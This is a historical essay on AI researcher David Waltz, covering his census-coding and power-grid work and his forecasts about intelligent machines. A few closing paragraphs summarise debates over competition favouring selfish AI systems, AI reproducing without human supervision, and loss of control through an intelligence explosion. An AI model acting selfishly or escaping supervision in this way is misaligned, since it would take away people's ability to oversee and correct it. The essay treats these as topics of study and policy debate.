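For example, two matching features with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A high score can come from one very strong clue or from several moderate ones combined.

PACE compared the score of the best category with that of the runner-up and referred close calls to human clerks. The team set the thresholds so that its own answers were about as accurate as a clerk's, with error rates of around 10 percent for industries and 14 percent for occupations. The main measure was the share of responses each system could handle at that accuracy. Waltz (1991) had reported slightly different figures the year before in *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's*.

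| System | Industries handled | Occupations handled | Person-months to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 57% | 37% | 192 |
| PACE, as Waltz reported in 1991 | 67% | 53% | 4 |
| PACE, as Creecy and Masand reported in 1992 | 63% | 57% | 4 |

Waltz had allowed an error rate of 11 percent for industries, which may account for part of the higher figure. Either way, PACE did better on both tasks, by a wide margin on occupations. He estimated that PACE, running on a machine that cost about 1 million dollars, would have saved over 2 million dollars in clerical work compared with the expert system.

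The gap in labor is even larger, but neither total includes the work of creating the 132,247 coded responses. The bureau needed them only to test its expert system, whereas PACE could not have run without them. Creecy and Masand argued that this was no real disadvantage, since anyone who wants to measure such a system needs a similar collection anyway. That argument is good for the census but weaker for tasks with few reliable past decisions. The systems were also at different stages. The bureau used the expert system in 1990, with more than 500 clerks in Kansas City coding the responses it could not handle, while PACE remained an experiment. Making PACE ready for a national census would have taken more than four person-months, though hardly enough to close a gap of 188 person-months.

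The team kept the test responses out of PACE's memory and calculated the weights without them, so PACE could not look up the answers. But the stored and test responses came from the same 1980 sample, and people may have described their work differently ten years later. The team also tried many scoring methods and reported the best for each task, which tends to make results look a little better than they would on new data.

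A larger memory would probably have helped. Doubling the number of stored cases raised the share of correct answers by three or four percentage points, with no sign of leveling off at the full 132,000. Waltz's explanation was that in many subjects a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare. Rules can cover the common ones, but covering the rest may take almost as many rules as there are cases. A memory already contains the rare cases, and one example may be enough. Creecy and Masand mentioned Legionnaires' disease, where the first patient would have resembled nobody in a medical database, but the second would have resembled the first.

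In the same report, Waltz wrote that the method's "only" drawbacks were that it needed a great deal of memory and computing power and made decisions more slowly than a neural network would. Three years earlier, however, he had described the trouble with histories and doses. The report promoted commercial uses of his employer's machines, and the earlier essay is the better guide to the method's limits.

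Waltz's part in the study is hard to separate from that of his co-authors. Creecy brought the problem, the data and an earlier attempt at a solution, and Waltz is named last of the four. His clearest contribution was the method itself, which he developed with Stanfill. He continued to use it with others. Columbia University's *Selected Papers* lists a 1992 study with Masand and Gordon Linoff on classifying news stories, and a 1998 paper with Simon Kasif and others that gave the method a basis in probability theory.

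### New York's power grid

At Columbia, Waltz's group worked on predicting equipment failures with Con Edison, the utility that supplies New York City with electricity. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) puts the high-voltage underground distribution cable at more than 94,000 miles and notes that some sections from Thomas Edison's time were still in use. A utility cannot replace that much equipment at once, but if it can predict which parts are most likely to fail, it can inspect or replace those first instead of waiting for a breakdown.

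An early part of the project dealt with feeders, the cables that distribute high-voltage power around the city. In 2006 Philip Gross, Waltz and twelve co-authors published a method for estimating how susceptible each feeder was to failure. Another part concerned manholes, where faults in the cables can cause fires and explosions. *Machine Learning for Power Grid Reliability* (Rudin, 2012) presented that work at a meeting of INFORMS, an operations research society, where it was a semifinalist for an award for innovation in analytics.

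The utility's records were much less orderly than the census responses, which clerks and experts had checked for a test. Rudin and colleagues wrote that the data was raw but that the models they built from it were accurate enough to help maintain the grid. Members of the project also built software that checked the quality of the incoming data, the accuracy of the predictions and the improvement in the grid's reliability, and put a prototype into operation in New York.

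Working with a utility can reveal problems that a study like the census one cannot. A program can score well on stored records by predicting failures that nobody has time to prevent, or by relying on information that arrives too late to be useful. Engineers who have to plan repairs will soon notice both problems. But practical use also makes accuracy harder to measure. If the company replaces a cable because the program ranked it as risky, nobody can tell whether it would have failed. Showing that the predictions reduced failures would require a comparison with similar equipment that the company maintained in the usual way. The judgment that the models could assist with maintenance therefore does not establish how many failures they prevented.

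Con Edison's commitment to the project is easier to document, since the company and Columbia jointly received a patent in 2014, two years after Waltz died. *Machine learning for power grid* (Anderson, Huang and colleagues, 2014) names Waltz among at least 17 inventors, but the list is mostly alphabetical and doesn't show who contributed what. Waltz directed the center, called the power grid the main application of his research at the time, and was the second author of the 2012 paper, after Cynthia Rudin. He clearly led the work, but with so many collaborators, there is little basis for crediting particular models to him. The same is true of the group's research on warning of epileptic seizures, where a prediction is also useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act.

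## Waltz's forecasts and arguments about intelligent machines

Most of Waltz's systems did one job each, such as coding census answers or ranking electrical cables by risk, but in his essays he asked what it would take to build a machine as intelligent as a person. He gave his fullest answer in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, which he published in the journal Daedalus in 1988, while he was at Thinking Machines. He believed people could build such a machine, "perhaps within our lifetimes", but not by extending the methods AI researchers had used until then.

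### Three obstacles

The first obstacle he named was the lack of a science of cognition. Nobody knew how perception, memory or attention worked, or how to organize a machine that would have them. Nobody could describe the knowledge people are born with either, including whatever makes an infant attend to some features of the world and ignore others. Waltz thought a machine would absorb encyclopedias easily but understand them only shallowly unless it could perceive things and had some grasp of the physical and social world.

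The second obstacle was software. Waltz cited Frederick Brooks, who had worked on a large operating system at IBM and argued that adding more people does not speed up a project. If the best programming team has about five members, no team could write a mind by hand, and the machine would have to learn much of its own structure from experience. Waltz expected the third obstacle, hardware, to be the easiest to overcome.

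His colleague Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, doubted that the science had to come first. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* (Hillis, 1988), published in the same issue, he described how he bred programs to sort numbers, letting the fastest and most accurate reproduce, with occasional random changes, for tens of thousands of generations. The resulting programs were very efficient, but he could not explain in detail how they worked. Later events support Hillis on this point. Developers built the large language models of the 2020s without a finished science of cognition, and they still cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers.

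### The case against search and rules

Waltz argued that heuristic search had worked only because researchers had made the problems easy. A user stated the problem, the program had few actions to choose from, and it could usually take its time. A machine acting in the world would have to decide which problems to work on, and he saw no way for it to search through the vast number of actions available. He thought the field had settled on search partly because it suited computers with a single processor, and partly because psychologists in the 1950s had asked people to describe their thoughts as they solved problems, which made thinking look like trial and error.

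Hand-written rules had a different weakness, which John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had named the qualification problem. The rule that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins, ostriches, dead birds, birds with their feet in cement, birds that have learned from electric shocks not to try, and so on with no obvious end. Waltz also thought words were too coarse to be the units of thought. He compared conversation to charades, because the speaker gives only a few clues and the listener supplies most of the meaning from memory.

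Waltz proposed combining an associative memory, such as a neural network or a memory-based reasoning system, with a conventional AI program. The memory would supply a possible answer, and the conventional program would check whether the new case differed from earlier ones in some way that mattered. For the longer term, he favored Minsky's "society of mind", a theory in which a mind consists of a great many simple modules.

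Waltz expected neural networks to learn only the modules. He thought it "very unlikely" that a whole mind could organize itself from a large, randomly connected network, because infants and newborn animals already have highly organized senses. This prediction has not held up well. A large language model starts with random connection strengths and learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason within one fairly uniform network. Its designers choose the architecture, but they build in far less than Waltz thought necessary.

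### The hardware forecast

Waltz estimated when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers of the time. A Connection Machine cost about $4 million and handled some 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second. Five of them would handle 1.8 × 10¹³, about one four-millionth of the brain's rate by an estimate he took from Jack Schwartz, another contributor to the issue. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a major funder of American computing research, was aiming for a thousandfold gain in ten years. If that pace continued, Waltz wrote, a $20 million machine would match the brain by 2012. His numbers give a slightly earlier date, since a four-millionfold gain takes about 22 years at that rate.

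Schwartz estimated the brain's memory at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, or 40 million gigabytes. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million in 1988, so matching the brain would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. But the price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. Six more tenfold falls would bring the cost to $20 million by 2017. In a footnote, Waltz added that disks and other mass storage would be cheap enough well before then.

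The table compares his forecast with approximate retail prices in 2017.

| | Price per gigabyte | Price of 40 million gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, Waltz's 1988 figure | $500,000 | $20 trillion |
| Memory chips, his forecast for 2017 | $0.50 | $20 million |
| Memory chips, actual 2017 | $5–10 | $200–400 million |
| Hard disks, actual 2017 | about $0.03 | about $1.2 million |

Memory chips cost ten to twenty times what Waltz had forecast. That is a small error for a thirty-year forecast, because it means prices fell tenfold about every six years instead of every five. He was right about disks, which fell below 50 cents a gigabyte in the mid-2000s. But disks are much slower than memory chips, so a program can't use that much material stored on a disk at anything close to the speed of thought.

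The processing forecast is harder to check, because computer makers no longer measure speed in bits per second. If one operation on a 64-bit number counts as 64 bits, Schwartz's estimate for the brain comes to about 10¹⁸ operations a second. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022, at a cost of about $600 million. By this rough conversion, the first machine to match Schwartz's estimate arrived ten years later than Waltz forecast and cost thirty times his budget.

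The estimate for the brain is much less certain than any of these prices. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose chart of computing power Waltz later used, started from the retina. He explained to NOVA that about a million nerve fibers each carry ten results a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to produce each result, or a billion instructions a second in total. He scaled this up to about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Even at 32 bits per instruction, that is about one twenty-thousandth of Schwartz's figure. On Waltz's assumed trend, Moravec's estimate would have moved the date from 2012 to about 1998.

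Waltz expected the science and software of machine intelligence to take longer than the hardware. He thought they would take until "well beyond 2017", and that a finished machine might then need twenty years to learn what an adult knows. This forecast was too cautious. General-purpose language models reached the public in the early 2020s, and by 2026 the best of them did much intellectual work as well as a specialist. Training one takes months rather than twenty years, because thousands of processors can work through more text in that time than anyone could read in a lifetime.

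### Alien minds and human motives

Waltz expected intelligent machines to seem alien. They might perfectly recall huge amounts of information, and they would have no recognizable human emotions unless someone programmed them in. They also would not have motives in the ordinary sense. People avoid pain, eat and care for their children because evolution gave them drives that preserve the species, whether or not they understand that purpose. But Waltz thought it might be useful to give a machine something like frustration or confusion, so that it could tell when to ask for advice or give up.

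He also noted that a single machine could gather experience for years and then suddenly be copied into many. He left open what kind of intelligence this would be. Companies now run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each in a separate conversation.

In conversation, though, language models seem much less alien than Waltz expected. They learn from human writing, so they readily produce expressions of sympathy, humor and regret that nobody programmed individually, whether or not they feel anything. Hillis came closer when he imagined teaching an artificial mind much as one teaches a child, resulting in "a human intelligence sustained within an artificial mind".

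Waltz's point about motives also assumed that a designer would have to supply them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has since argued that competition could favor selfish AI systems even if nobody wanted them, much as natural selection favors selfish traits in animals. *The Selfish Machine* replies that human developers do the selecting and can choose docile and obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. But it accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger society. The debate continued in May 2026, when Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* discussed a new paper on it by two biologists and an AI researcher. Both sides agree that selection can shape what a machine does, so Waltz's exception, "unless deliberately programmed in", is too narrow.

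### What intelligence is for

Ten years later, in *The Importance of Importance*, his presidential address to AAAI, Waltz started from evolution. He argued that it is fruitless to ask what intelligence is and better to ask what it is for, which he said was survival. With only slight exaggeration, he said, the brain keeps asking, "Can I eat this, can it eat me?"

People can react in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to respond, so a signal can pass through no more than about 100 neurons in a row before a person reacts. Waltz concluded that the brain has little time for step-by-step reasoning or for backing up after a mistake. He inferred that it must instead have many short chains running in parallel from perception to action, along with other systems that monitor these chains and learn to predict them.

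In Waltz's account, emotion controls what the brain learns. When events go as expected, little needs to change. After a shock or a triumph, people remember even irrelevant details, such as the weather or a song that was playing, and go over them for a long time. Waltz thought this helped people distinguish similar situations that end very differently, since someone who kept only a general summary of the first may have discarded the one detail that set it apart from the second. Memory-based reasoning keeps whole cases for much the same reason, though Waltz did not draw the comparison in the address.

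Waltz argued that importance judgment, his term for telling what matters in a situation, also shapes perception. He showed the audience a photograph of an orangutan in a tree. A photographer would study the composition and the habitat, an animal collector would look for a way to sneak up on the orangutan, and a conservationist would check for poachers near the base of the trees. A program given a list of objects and relations would have most of this work done for it. Waltz thought that most of intelligence lay in producing that list and that AI researchers had largely neglected the problem.

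Waltz concluded that intelligent machines would need goals and values to guide their choices, and would also need to model people. He thought even a machine with no emotions would have to simulate human emotions to understand why people act as they do, and that without this ability it would be "pretty useless" as a colleague or assistant.

### Waltz and McCarthy on logic

Waltz held that logic is among the last things people learn. In the 1988 essay he described an infant who learns separately that cuts, pinches and burns hurt, then forms a general idea of pain, and much later an idea of cause. He thought reasoning that follows logical rules would emerge from enough experience of a regular world, even if the system contained no such rules. In 1998 he added as evidence that most adults are poor at formal reasoning but do much better when the same problem concerns a social situation. He also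 cited people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who can speak fluently and understand others well but are very poor at reasoning about physical objects. Waltz argued that this pattern would be hard to explain if one logical engine served every kind of thought.

McCarthy defended the use of logic in the issue of Daedalus that included Waltz's essay. He wanted programs to store what they know as sentences in mathematical logic and to infer from them what to do, because a fact stated that way can be used for purposes its author never thought of. For the qualification problem, he proposed a logic in which conclusions are provisional. The program assumes that a bird can fly unless it has evidence that the bird is abnormal, and withdraws the conclusion if it learns that the bird is dead. Waltz wrote that he shared some researchers' pessimism about such logics.

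His evidence from psychology does not settle the dispute, because McCarthy was proposing a way to build machines, which need not reason as people do. Later systems have borrowed from both men. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, uses a trained network to propose steps in a mathematical proof and a formal logic checker to test them. Waltz recommended a similar combination of learned guesses and logical checks in 1988.

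### Go, text and hand-coding

Waltz told his 1998 audience that human Go champions faced no threat from AI programs "anytime soon". Go players depend on recognizing patterns on the board, and he considered machine perception primitive. The forecast held for a long time. In 2006 the AI researcher James Hendler titled a magazine column "Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go", according to a contents list from VLDB (2006). DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

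AlphaGo supports Waltz's diagnosis more than it supports his low opinion of search. Its neural networks judged positions and suggested moves, supplying the pattern recognition he had found missing, but it also searched through possible continuations. More recent language models also do better at mathematics when they write out long chains of steps and go back over their mistakes.

His doubts about learning from text have held up less well. He said that statistical methods applied to text "simply won't do it all" unless perception could support language learning. His example was the sentence "My dachshund bit our postman on the ear", which is odd because a dachshund cannot normally reach a postman's ear. Waltz thought that noticing this took perceptual reasoning. Models trained only on text can explain the oddity, because people have written a lot about the size of dogs and the position of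 ears. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* goes further and argues that AI became general as soon as developers began training language models this way and using them interactively, since such a model can attempt any task a user can describe.

Waltz was right that perception is a hard problem in itself, as the long wait for a strong Go program suggests. But models became very capable with language without developers first solving perception, which he had doubted was possible.

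The prediction about hand-coding was the least successful of the three. Waltz described experiments in which infants a few months old were surprised when a board seemed to pass through a solid block. He inferred that such knowledge is innate in people and that programmers would have to put it into machines. He admired large hand-built language systems, including one from his own institute with about a quarter of a million lines of code and another that two people had developed over 14 years. In 1988 he had written that hand-coding would be too slow and unreliable for the whole task. His later prediction didn't contradict this, since he never said that hand-coding would be enough, but the 1988 statement was closer to what happened, because today's models acquire most of their knowledge of language and objects from data.

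### Values and planning

By 2006 Waltz was writing more about what people would buy. In *Introducing the Future of AI*, Hendler (2006) explained that he had invited Waltz and other well-known researchers to speculate about the field's future. Waltz (2006) predicted in *Evolution, Sociobiology, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that "we'll get the AI that people are willing to pay for". He therefore expected specialized products long before human-level general intelligence, which he still regarded as the field's destiny. He thought the next systems would mostly be "cognitive prostheses", programs that do well what people do badly or dislike doing.

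Specialized systems did come first, and for many years they made up most of the AI that people used. But companies later found that customers would also pay for general models, including for writing and drawing, which many people enjoy and do well.

His view of machines' values developed more steadily. In 1988 he thought machines would lack human motives unless someone added them, and in 1998 he said that they needed values in order to act well. In 2006 he argued that if people were to trust AI systems and want to use them, the builders would have to "carefully consider and craft" the systems' values, both explicit and implicit. Implicit values include those a system might acquire without anyone having written them down.

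Waltz ended the 1988 essay by calling for "study and policy planning now" to increase the benefits of intelligent machines and limit the harm, but he did not propose a policy. He came closest to naming a danger in an endnote, where he quoted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and then remarked that the first highly intelligent mobile robots would probably be in tanks and fighter aircraft.

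Two decades later, Waltz took part in such a study, a panel on the long-term future of AI that AAAI convened in 2008. He chaired its group on ethical and legal challenges, and Mackworth was also a member of the panel. Waltz attended the panel's meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, and the program of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference, lists him among those who presented the panel's work that July.

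According to Horvitz and Selman's summary in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Waltz's group considered who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen. It also discussed whether existing law was adequate for systems that choose medical treatments or military targets, and machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings. The group saw value in more research on these questions, with help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

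The panel as a whole doubted that AI systems would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent successors, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. It still wanted more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems. Its doubts are harder to share now that AI models write much of the code used to develop their successors. Waltz did not chair the group that dealt with control, and the summary does not record his opinion on it. The panel did lead to longer-term work of the kind he had called for. Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces that study's origins to the panel.
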